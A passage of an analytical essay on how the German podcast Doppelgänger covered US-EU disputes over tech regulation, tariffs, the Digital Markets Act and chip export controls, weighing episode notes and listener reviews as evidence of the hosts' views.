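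In the summer of 2025 the dispute became part of the tariff negotiations. Watching America's *Big Tech Wants a Say in EU Law* (2025), a German commentary, describes a proposal to give American companies a say in how the EU applied its rules on their market power, in the hope that Trump would give way on tariffs. The commentator thought this would be good for the United States but disastrous for Europe, where the companies already had plenty of lobbyists. The notes to episode #470, from about the end of June, link to a report on the same pressure.

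The hosts returned to the subject for about two and a half minutes in episode #539. Doppelgänger lists the topic as the Trump government against European NGOs and the Digital Markets Act, but the headline of the linked report is about Trump's allies. The difference matters because a government can more easily disown a campaign by its allies. Whether the hosts made that distinction can be checked only in the recording.

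None of the nine episodes dates from Biden's presidency, so we can't use them to compare the hosts' views on Biden and Trump. One reviewer on Rephonic places the hosts in a "left-green bubble", and another jokes, in a five-star review, that they practically broadcast from the Green party's headquarters. Even if the reviewers are right, the hosts' party sympathies would be weak evidence of their opinion of chip controls. Biden introduced the controls, and Trump banned the H20 before he allowed its sale, so a critic of Trump could object to either decision.
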